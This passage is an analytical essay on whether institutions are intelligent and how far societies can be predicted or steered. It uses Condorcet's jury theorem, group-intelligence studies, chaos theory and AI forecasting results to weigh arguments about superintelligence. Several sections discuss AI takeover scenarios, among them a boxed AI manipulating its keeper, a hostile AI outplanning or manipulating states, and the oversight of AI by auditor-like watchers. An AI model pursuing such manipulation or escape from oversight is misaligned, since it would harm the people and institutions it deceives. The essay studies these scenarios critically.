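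The court can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of these conditions. For example, it could vote only on P and Q and deduce the verdict. The man would then have to pay, although two of the three judges think he should not. If the law also required the claim to have arrived in time, and each judge rejected a different one of the three requirements, every requirement would pass by two votes to one. The court would then order the man to pay although all three judges thought he owed nothing. Each judge was already consistent when the court was not, so the court's consistency comes from its procedure.

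An intelligent whole also doesn't imply intelligent parts. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran an experimental market in which computer programs made random bids and offers. The programs had no memory or strategy, but the rules stopped them from trading at a loss. They captured almost all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did in the same market. Efficient prices are therefore poor evidence that the traders are clever.

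Intelligent people can also work inside an institution without understanding what it does. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without knowing its role in the wider economy. The paper describes the system as "functionally more intelligent than he was".

### When a majority does better than its members

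The best-known mathematical argument that groups can be wiser than their members comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and every voter has the same better-than-even chance of getting it right. Suppose also that the voters' mistakes are independent of one another. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's chance of being right then rises as the group grows (keeping the number odd to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

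If three voters are each right 60 percent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 75 percent for 11 voters and 98 percent for 101. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is wrong 98 percent of the time, because voting strengthens whatever tendency the voters already have.

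The assumption that jurors err independently is the weak point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not guarantee this independence. Two jurors who never speak may still have heard the same lying witness, learned the same mistaken theory, or sat in the same hot and noisy room.

Suppose the evidence is good three times out of four and misleading otherwise. Each voter is right 70 percent of the time when the evidence is good and 30 percent of the time when it is misleading. A single voter is still right 60 percent of the time on average, but adding voters now improves the group's accuracy much less.

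| Number of voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75% |

A group of any size can be right at most 75 percent of the time, because adding voters does not improve the evidence. If everyone copies one opinion leader, the gain from adding voters disappears, and 101 voters are right 60 percent of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters "notoriously" violate the independence assumption. They prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups.

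Even that requires voters of similar ability. If two independent voters who are each right 60 percent of the time join an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79 percent of the time, because the two newcomers are sometimes both wrong and outvote the expert. A group that counts every vote equally can therefore be less reliable than its best member.

Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote among a thousand of them might be hardly more reliable than one copy's answer. Giving them different information would help. In human groups, discussion before a vote lets each member use more evidence, but it also makes their errors more alike.

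Condorcet's theorem also applies only when the question has a correct answer. A jury's question usually does, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not. But parliaments often have to decide between people who want different things, and a vote may settle such a conflict without discovering anything.

### Experiments on small groups

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in Science that groups have a general factor of their own, which they called c, for collective intelligence. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three did tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and the first factor accounted for 43 percent of the variance. In the second study, with 152 groups, it accounted for 44 percent.

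A group's c was only weakly related to its members' own intelligence. Across both studies, c had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the highest scorer. It correlated somewhat better (0.26) with the members' skill at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Among groups whose conversations the researchers recorded, those dominated by a few speakers did worse, with a correlation of −0.41. Groups with more women did better, largely because women scored higher on the photograph test.

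If these results are right, an employer who wants an intelligent team should worry less about hiring intelligent people. But the tasks need not be strongly correlated to produce a first factor of this size. With five tasks, an average correlation of 0.29 is enough for the first factor to explain 43 percent of the variance.

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reexamined the evidence in 2017 and found weak support for a general factor, which explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. Differences in effort can also produce such a factor. If the tasks have nothing in common, but a tenth of the groups make little effort and score two standard deviations lower on all of them, any two tasks will correlate at 0.26, and the first component of five tasks will account for 41 percent of the variance.

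In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people in which members' individual IQs accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from having more women or from taking turns evenly.

Christoph Riedl and colleagues answered with a much larger analysis in 2021, combining 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They concluded that the factor is real, and that how well a group works together predicts it better than the members' individual skill does. Woolley and another member of the original team co-wrote the analysis, so it was not an independent check. The sample is large enough to make a consistent difference between groups fairly believable. It is harder to say how much of that difference comes from the members' own intelligence, since Bates and Gupta got such a different answer.

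A general factor only describes differences between groups, so it doesn't show whether a group is more intelligent than its members. Five strangers working on puzzles for an afternoon are also a poor model of a finance ministry, which has written rules, a budget, a chain of command and staff who have known each other for years.

### How organisations suppress thought

Large organisations often discourage people from using their intelligence. The management scholars Mats Alvesson and André Spicer called this "functional stupidity" in a 2012 article. They mean that people are unable or unwilling to use their minds except in narrow and safe ways. Employees stop questioning assumptions and asking for reasons, and they think about how to reach a target without asking whether it makes sense. A clever analyst might spend a week polishing slides for a company's third reorganisation in five years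 without asking why it is needed.

Alvesson and Spicer call this kind of stupidity functional because it has benefits. An office where everybody demanded a justification for everything would get little done, and people who keep their doubts to themselves feel more certain and often get promoted. Managers encourage it, for example by praising a positive attitude and treating critics as disloyal. It does harm later if the doubts turn out to be justified.

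Nokia's collapse in the smartphone market shows how this can happen in a company full of good engineers. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy studied it through interviews with 76 managers, engineers and outside experts. Middle managers feared their superiors' anger, so they said little about how far the company's operating system had fallen behind. Top managers feared competitors and investors, and demanded faster results based on much too optimistic information. In terms of the jury theorem, the company had many people who could judge independently, but it did not combine their judgments.

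The theory describes such cases better than it predicts them. Alvesson and Spicer developed it through argument and examples, and did not measure how common functional stupidity is. It can also explain almost any outcome, because stupidity counts as functional while a firm runs smoothly and as harmful once the firm gets into trouble.

A commenter on *Against intelligence*, a post that doubts how useful intelligence is, calls corporations "mazes", where employees put much of their effort into work that benefits themselves but does little for the company. An AI that replaced all the managers might remove some of this waste. If so, an organisation of machines could outperform a human one even if no machine in it was smarter than the person it replaced.

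### Four views of what institutions are

Writers who treat institutions as information processors largely agree on how institutions work. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi start from the work of Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer. Simon argued that human minds are too limited to find the best solution to most problems, so people settle for one that is good enough. Institutions help by pooling what many people know and directing their attention.

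To do this on a large scale, an institution has to work with what Farrell and Shalizi call "coarse-grainings", simplified summaries that leave out most of the detail. On a small scale, macaques signal submission to stronger animals, which gives the troop a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so no monkey has to remember every fight. In a market, the summaries are prices. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, points out that a company that makes car batteries needs to know what lithium costs but not how anybody mines it. Governments use categories such as "unemployed" or "disabled" in a similar way. Nobody can recover the full details from these summaries, and people who don't fit the categories can suffer badly.

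Farrell and Shalizi deny that markets, bureaucracies or current AI systems have anything that could reasonably count as intentions. Farrell was blunter about all of them in an earlier essay: "None are actually intelligent". He compares the apparent will of a market to the pointer on a Ouija board, which seems to spell out its own messages because several people are pushing it at once. But Farrell and Shalizi also credit these institutions with "collective cognition and problem solving" on an unprecedented scale. Their denial that institutions want or choose anything is therefore compatible with thinking that institutions solve problems extremely well.

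In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, describes almost the same mechanism but gives it the opposite label. He says that machines, bureaucracies and markets all reduce reality to narrow inputs, such as bits, entries on a form or prices, and then look for patterns. This lets them handle far more information than one mind could, but it also makes them brittle and notoriously lacking in common sense. Markets usually get their data by tempting people into revealing it, bureaucracies by demanding it, and machines by scavenging for it.

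Danzig can call all of these artificial intelligences because he defines intelligence loosely, as a cluster of attributes that includes an opaque ability to turn information into something more valuable. He says that intelligence, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder. Because his definition includes opacity, it has the odd consequence that a market would become less intelligent if economists learned to predict it perfectly, even though it would still set the same prices. Danzig more or less accepts this, noting that people dismiss a system they can easily understand as "just computation". The economist Brad DeLong, in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, uses the similar term "slow-AI" and also applies it to professions and ideologies.

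So far the disagreement is mostly about the meaning of a word. Christian List and Philip Pettit make the more substantive claim that some groups really do have beliefs and goals. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A shipping company, for example, has sales forecasts, a profit target and people who can order another ship. List counts firms, courts, universities and states as agents, but not a crowd of pedestrians or workers who go on strike together. He suggests thinking of group agents as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics.

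List's main argument is that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, as when they model the Cold War as a contest between two strategic players. If an explanation needs some property, he says, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same kind of reason. A group can be an agent even if its members disagree bitterly, as long as explaining what it does requires treating it as one.

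The discursive dilemma supports this view. To stay consistent, a court sometimes has to adopt a conclusion that most or even all of its judges reject, so talk about what the court believes isn't simply shorthand for what most of its judges believe. List thinks this matters for responsibility as well. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no individual bore legal responsibility that seemed to match the harm. List argues that the gap might have closed if the law had treated the company itself as responsible.

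There is reason to doubt that we must treat institutions as agents to explain what they do. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that treating a government as one rational actor leaves important facts unexplained. The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in secrecy, but its troops built the launch sites in the standard Soviet layout, without camouflage, where American spy planes could recognise them. These actions make much more sense if separate organisations were following their own routines than if a single actor had planned them all. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who studies how individuals came to coordinate their intentions.

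Still, a government may be an agent to some extent even if it is a poor example of one. The same is true of people, who also have habits that defeat their plans. Markets, however, have no forecast, target or budget of their own, and List does not include them among his examples. Farrell and Shalizi's denial of intentions is therefore much more convincing for the lithium market than for a mining company.

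Evans and his co-authors argue that human intelligence is "already a collective property", and so reject the contrast between an intelligent individual and a social system. They say every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit, not from better brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, so no one had to rediscover it all. Writing, law and bureaucracy then created institutions that could coordinate over longer periods than any of their members.

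Evans and colleagues draw some of their evidence from AI models that reason at length before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1. They say these models produce something like an internal debate, with questions and corrections from different points of view. The models developed this pattern when developers rewarded them only for correct answers, and the researchers report that strengthening it improved accuracy.

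This is decent evidence that argument improves reasoning, but it also supports the opposing view. If one model can supply all the voices in a debate, a single machine may get some of the benefits of a committee. The broader thesis also doesn't easily explain differences between individuals, such as why one child is much better at algebra than another with the same language, school and mathematics teacher.

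### Corporations as a precedent

In a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, as a collective system. *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists* argues that markets have the four features people fear in AI. Markets are superintelligent, because they produce far more than the same people could without organisation. They improve themselves, as the exponential growth of the world economy shows. They are hard to align with human interests, as monopolies and other market failures show. And they are black boxes, since nobody knows everything that goes into making even a pencil. Because humanity has survived centuries of markets, the post concludes that these four features are not enough to make something a threat to human existence.

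The conclusion follows if markets and a superintelligence have the features to the same degree. But "more productive than people without any organisation" is a very low standard for superintelligence. Markets also need people, because a market that killed all its traders would cease to exist. A population of machines that could maintain its own power plants would not have that reason to keep humans alive.

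Humanity's survival is also a poor measure of how safe these institutions have been, because some have destroyed smaller populations. The Dutch East India Company had shareholders and accountants in Amsterdam and its own army in Asia. In 1621 it wanted to control the trade in nutmeg, which then grew only on the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia. Its forces killed, enslaved or drove out nearly all of the roughly 15,000 people who lived there.

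Defenders of the power argument also reply, more generally, that corporations aren't a precedent for superintelligence. In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence* can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. He imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. *Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general fields. *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals.

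A firm has some of the advantage of what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but no existing firm has enough of it to meet his definition. Large organisations do best when they can split a job into parts and work on them at the same time. Boeing and Airbus, for example, can design every component of a modern airliner, which no individual could do.

Firms don't have the advantage of speed. When each step of a problem depends on the one before, adding staff helps little, and a firm may take longer than one person because its staff have to explain the problem to each other.

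Institutions also lack quality in Bostrom's sense. A speaker in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* says that organisations are not usually the best at composing novels or proving theorems, and that they depend on brains that have to fit inside a skull. A large firm can choose the best idea from many people, but the gains shrink quickly as the firm grows. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 ideas should be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Making the firm a thousand times larger therefore adds only about 1.6 standard deviations, provided somebody in it can recognise the best idea.

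In 1999, one exceptional chess player, Garry Kasparov, played a game against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each move over the internet. They had a day to decide each move, advice from four strong young players, and an online forum for analysing the position together. Kasparov won in 62 moves, after four months. He found the game very hard, and the crowd played far better than a typical voter could have alone. But the crowd needed a lot of organisation and time to get even that close, and Kasparov's advantage in skill was well within the human range.

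These differences make corporations a weaker reason for comfort, but they do not show that a machine would beat them. Humanity would also defend itself through institutions, so a machine of the quality kind, smarter than any person, would face governments and companies with thousands of specialists working on different parts of the problem at once. It would reliably win only with an advantage large enough to outweigh their combined work, or with enough copies of itself to match it.

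People have learned to restrain corporations and bureaucracies to some extent, mostly by setting other institutions to watch them. Danzig lists auditors, inspectors and judges, and expects something similar for machines. He proposes treating an evolving AI system like a junior official, who starts on probation and must pass regular reviews before getting wider responsibilities. He also warns that controls on markets and bureaucracies developed over centuries, and that we will have much less time to develop them for machine intelligence. This kind of oversight depends on the watchers being able to understand what they watch. An auditor can follow a company's accounts because people of about the same intelligence wrote them.

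### True by one definition, false by the other

If intelligence means skill at reasoning, the claim that institutions are unintelligent systems with intelligent parts is largely true. A ministry could excel at a reasoning test by giving it to its best mathematician, but the reasoning would be hers. The ministry itself contributes procedures, which can combine sound judgments into a contradiction or keep a correct warning from reaching anyone who could act on it. The claim has exceptions, because good procedures can also make a group more reliable than its members.

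If intelligence means the ability to reach goals across a wide range of situations, many institutions are intelligent. A functioning state can collect taxes, contain an epidemic, build a railway and fight a war, none of which an individual could do alone. Markets are an exception because they have no goals of their own. Patel objects to this definition because it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. It would also make the Soviet state more intelligent than Stalin.

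Someone making the limits argument can therefore cite the state as an example of power without much intelligence only if they mean intelligence in the first sense. In the second sense, a powerful state is a very intelligent system, and if it defeated a clever machine, the more intelligent side would have won.

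## How far large groups of people can be predicted and steered

A machine that could not defeat a state in open conflict might still manipulate the people who run that state, or follow a plan too long and intricate for anyone to notice. Both seem to require predicting what people will do. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes an extreme example of such a plan. A machine locked in a box says something that makes its keeper use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets, which starts a chain of events that ends with tiny factories that can kill everybody. AI Impacts calls this sort of plan ridiculous because some step in the chain would depend on a process that no intelligence can predict. Few people base the argument that intelligence brings power on a plan this elaborate, but the same limit might also defeat more modest plans.

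### The prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An initial error δ grows to about δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is the rate at which errors grow. A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches Δ, the largest the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, big improvements in measurement add little forecasting time. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only 6.9/λ. If errors double every day, that is about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement adds another ten days.

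Heninger and Johnson (2023) used this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, to argue that some abilities have a ceiling that no amount of intelligence can raise. The simplest case is pinball. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction among three round posts, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the next. A ball slightly off its expected path hits the curved surface at a slightly different angle, so the gap between the two paths grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An error the width of an atom therefore reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next post. Here λ is ln 5, or 1.6 per bounce, so aiming a thousand times more accurately would make about four more bounces predictable.

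*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gets a similar result from a rule that squares a number, subtracts 1.9 and repeats. If the number is a position in metres and each step takes a second, measuring the starting position a million times more accurately extends how far ahead the position can be predicted from 49 seconds to 74.

Weather forecasters meet the limit in practice. Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, simulations do worse than averages of past weather in the same place. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, put the limit in simulations at about two weeks, when tiny disturbances have spread to the largest weather patterns. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, describes a fixed horizon that applies however small the initial error is, which is a stricter limit than the formula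 gives. This can happen because small eddies change faster than large ones, so each extra level of detail extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first added a day, the second half a day, the third a quarter and so on, the total would never reach two days. ECMWF, the European weather centre, reports that it is still hard to beat historical averages three to four weeks ahead with machine-learning systems.

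Good methods can still forecast very well within the horizon. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 simple chaotic systems, and the best stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Over 24 Lyapunov times, an error grows by a factor of about 26 billion, so those forecasts must have started from minute errors, which are possible with simulated data but not with observations of people.

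### From physics to societies

Nobody has measured λ for a country. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds good evidence of chaos in single neurons and small networks of them, where errors can grow within a fraction of a second. The evidence is mixed for the whole brain and limited for societies. The clearest social example is road traffic, which can be chaotic. Financial markets also show some signs of chaos, but chaos is hard to distinguish from noise, and traders who found a pattern would exploit it until it disappeared.

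Averages can be predictable even when individuals are not. Nobody can say which Americans will die on the roads next year, but the number will probably be near 40,000. Many small errors also shrink. A commuter who oversleeps catches the next train, and the rush hour looks the same. Institutions produce a lot of this regularity because their rules and deadlines make people predictable to one another. Heninger and Johnson caution that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves shift unpredictably. A country in a revolution may be one of these systems.

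AI Impacts also concludes that a machine could not manipulate someone by copying their brain, trying a thousand arguments on the copy and using the one that worked, because the copy's behaviour would diverge from the original's within about a second. A machine could still exploit greed, loneliness and respect for uniforms, as con artists do. AI Impacts expects the best models of people to be rules of thumb like those con artists use, and thinks it plausible that the limit on manipulation is fairly low. It suggested checking this against the most effective brainwashing that humans have managed, but had not done so.

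*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning. Since people do plan, the world must have some regularity. The dispute is about how much of it people have missed that a more intelligent mind could find, and that can't be settled with physics.

### Long-term strategy

Barak and Edelman think superior reasoning adds little to long-range forecasts. They argue that a sophisticated forecaster beats a simple rule by a wide margin over short periods, but that both get worse as the period gets longer, until neither does better than a crude baseline. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip both the questions that a rule of thumb can answer and the questions that nobody can. Superior reasoning helps with the questions in between. Barak and Edelman place engineering, law and medicine in this middle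 range, and running a company or a country at longer range, where they expect diminishing returns. Part of their evidence is the Swedish test scores, on which chief executives do worse than doctors.

Barak and Edelman then imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run and staffed entirely by AI. The human's adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to increase market share, a reason the human can check. An AI chief executive would gain a large advantage only from strategies that nobody could explain this way, like a chess program's queen sacrifice that makes sense only after working through every reply. They see little or no evidence that such strategies work in business, where too many unforeseen events would disrupt them. They also doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly. So they expect the AI chief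 executive to have a small advantage or none.

They apply the same comparison to takeover. A hostile AI with long-term goals would face people who had AI systems equally capable at short tasks, so to prevail it would have to gain a great deal from long-term planning.

AI Impacts accepts part of this, but replies that predictability depends on how chaotic or complex a system is, not on how far ahead one looks. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries in advance, but nobody can predict a pinball's path for more than a few seconds. AI Impacts also thinks people with narrow AI tools probably could not compete with a superintelligence, because humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. On its reading, Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero. One of their readers added that a machine needs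 only one superhuman strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy.

The two firms in the essay also differ in speed, which the essay hardly discusses. A human who insists on an explanation needs time to hear it. That delay would be ruinous in currency trading but would matter little in deciding where to build a steelworks.

Barak and Edelman also argue that it is hard to train a system to carry out long plans. If each step has a 10 percent chance of ending the plan in failure, only about one attempt in 200 survives 50 steps, so a system rewarded only at the end has very little to learn from. They noted that reinforcement learning had had little success outside games at the time. Developers have since used it widely, though mostly on tasks that a program can grade.

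### Predicting lives and hit songs

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how well anybody can predict individual lives. Its Fragile Families Challenge used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Competitors received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. They were given six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit", whether the household had been evicted or had suffered material hardship, and whether a parent had been laid off or had taken job training.

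The organisers scored the 160 teams by R², which is 0 for guessing the average every time and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries got about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables (the mother's race, education and marital status, plus an earlier measure of the outcome) did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others.

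About 2,100 families is a small training set for machine learning, and the organisers withheld genetic and geographic data for privacy reasons. A system that could read people's messages and bank statements would probably do better, but a cleverer method might not have done better with the same data. The teams used many different techniques, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and they all predicted badly for the same families.

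Crowds are also hard to predict because people copy each other. In the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often people in the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the experiment repeated the same process eight times from the same starting point.

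The hits differed from world to world. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most of the others could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. When the researchers made popularity more conspicuous by listing the songs in order of downloads, the results became more unequal and harder to predict.

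The same sensitivity made the crowd easy to steer. In a follow-up with 12,207 people, published in 2008, Salganik and Watts reversed the rankings, making the least popular songs appear the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, though the very best ones eventually recovered. The researchers did not have to predict what any listener would do, but they controlled the rankings, and a manipulator would first have to gain similar control.

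### Friction

Listeners had no reason to deceive the researchers, but Elkus argues in The New Atlantis that people do have reason to deceive a planner who depends on them. He says they will mislead him, pursue their own interests and change their behaviour once he tries to manage it.

His main case is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Putin planned in secret with a small circle. He needed accurate reports on how Ukrainians would respond, collaborators to help his army, and unrest to weaken the government in Kyiv. But his informants told his spies what they wanted to hear, the spies did the same for senior officers, and so on up to Putin. Nobody in the chain had the power to contradict him.

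A machine might avoid that problem by reading the original reports instead of relying on frightened subordinates to summarise them. But American intelligence agencies, which had no reason to flatter Putin, also expected Kyiv to fall quickly, even though they correctly foresaw the invasion. Secretive planning by an isolated ruler also sometimes works. Putin decided to seize Crimea in 2014 with a handful of security chiefs, and Russia took it with hardly a shot fired.

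Elkus also describes Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to game the software that managed them. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at an airport would all switch off their apps just before a plane landed, wait for the software to register a shortage and raise fares, and then switch back on. The programmers had taken the number of available drivers as a given, but the drivers could change it once they understood how the software used it. Still, they gained only a few dollars a trip and went on working on the companies' terms.

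His remaining case, masks during Covid-19, is less clear-cut. He calls the experts' failure spectacular, but whether they failed depends on the goal. In August 2020, 85 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had worn a mask in shops all or most of the time in the previous month. People probably overstate how often they wear masks, and the figure varied by party and place. Even so, the experts got most people to do something new and unpleasant within a few months. That level of compliance might be enough for a plan that needs a majority, but not for one that fails if a tenth of the population resists.

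### Institutions in which nobody decides

Manipulating a court or a ministry usually means persuading whoever is in charge. Some institutions have nobody in charge, and it isn't obvious whether this makes them safer from manipulation.

A market price is hard to manipulate because there is no single person to persuade, and money spent on moving the price gives other people a reason to bet against the manipulator. Before the American election of 2012, one trader on the betting exchange Intrade bet heavily on Mitt Romney, perhaps to make his chances look better than they were. The economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found that this trader accounted for about a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks, and lost nearly $4 million. Romney's price stayed somewhat higher on Intrade than elsewhere, but Barack Obama remained the favourite.

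An office that applies rules mechanically can be easy to exploit. Between 2012 and 2015, the Danish tax authority refunded about 12.7 billion kroner of dividend tax to foreign claimants who had no right to it. Much of the money went to a scheme run by Sanjay Shah, a British hedge-fund manager, whose claimants applied for refunds on shares they had never owned. Clerks paid if the paperwork was in order. Shah only had to know which documents the office required, so he could succeed without corrupting a minister or predicting what any official would think. A Danish court sentenced him to 12 years in prison in 2024.

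The two cases differ partly in their incentives. Intrade's other users profited by correcting the price, while no clerk in Copenhagen earned anything by refusing a claim. Shah's method was also limited. It got him money that the rules already granted to anyone with the right papers, but it could not have changed Denmark's foreign policy, and the refunds stopped once officials understood what was happening. A machine might study the rules of thousands of institutions at once and take a little money from each. This would not make the institutions obey it, though it could use the money to buy some obedience.

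### Steering by feedback

People can balance a broom on one hand without calculating how it will fall, by watching it and moving the hand. If someone corrects a chaotic system every τ, and each correction leaves an error of δ, the error never grows beyond about δe^(λτ), where λ is the rate at which errors grow exponentially. In Heninger's pinball game, if a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, the error would grow only fivefold between nudges, and the player could keep the ball between the posts indefinitely.

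A long comment on Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* mainly objects that players can get very high scores without predicting a dozen bounces. The commenter thinks Heninger concedes this when he notes that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on the flippers and sending it up safe ramps. The comment argues that speed, foresight and force can replace one another. Its example is the fusion reactor, where fast control systems hold a plasma that would otherwise escape in milliseconds.

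According to *Chaos in Humans*, control of this kind requires that the controller's signals can affect whatever is causing the errors, and that they arrive before the errors have grown too large. A social network comes close to meeting both conditions, because its software records what people click on within seconds and can change what they see next. A central bank is much worse placed, because it learns about inflation weeks late and a change in interest rates may take more than a year to have its full effect. Correcting too eagerly under such delays makes things worse, as when someone in a shower keeps turning the tap before the water has responded to the last turn.

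Feedback removes much of the need for foresight, but only for someone who already has fast information and effective controls, and who can survive mistakes. Someone learning to balance a broom can try again each time it falls, but the leaders of a failed coup rarely get another attempt.

### Predicting better than one's rivals

Another commenter on the pinball post says that an AI "doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans". *Limits of the Technological Singularity* similarly concedes that a machine that could foresee share prices five seconds before its competitors would dominate trading. Someone with a 52 percent chance of winning each even-odds bet will be ahead after 1,000 bets about nine times out of ten, and almost certainly after 10,000. But this advantage comes from repetition, so someone who stakes everything on one attempt to seize power gains very little from having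 a 52 percent chance of being right instead of 50.

AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. In 2025 a system built by the British start-up Mantic came eighth of 549 in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest. It was the first AI system to reach the top ten, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), which runs the contest, said that humans were still better and projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The professionals beat 173 bots on 297 questions that spring, but Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* shows that the gap had become small.

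On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems matched "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, on a continually updated set of questions.

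The Cup is a rather loose test. In 2025 it had only 60 questions, most entrants were amateurs, and the scoring favoured machines by rewarding entrants who answered many questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in that spring's Cup. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast on most of the questions, so only 21 of the many competitors it beat were that committed. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. He attributes the machines' success to speed, since in half an hour they can do research that would take him a week.

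A Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Luck probably contributed, since that is the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, has made 6 percent on $100,000 since June, but that record is too short to show much.

Some of the evidence on forecasting counts against Barak and Edelman. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Since skill extended the useful range fivefold even among humans, the horizon for political events is not as rigid as it is for pinball. But 300 days is well short of the decade over which a company or country plans, and a machine that matched the best human forecasters would not show how far machines could surpass them.

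Steering also requires conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to share prices if a given party won an election. These are harder than predicting who will win. A manipulator needs above all to predict the effects of its own actions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

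A hostile AI would also have to predict better than people who use AI forecasts of their own. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are already buying such forecasts and that the startup Mantic has worked for the British government.

### Plans that work whatever people do

Some plans hardly depend on predicting what people will do. When Louis XIV's army overran much of the Dutch Republic in 1672, the Dutch opened their sluices and flooded a strip of land in front of Holland. The French could not march through it, whatever their generals decided. The plan did depend on the weather. In December the water froze, and French troops were crossing the ice when a thaw forced them back.

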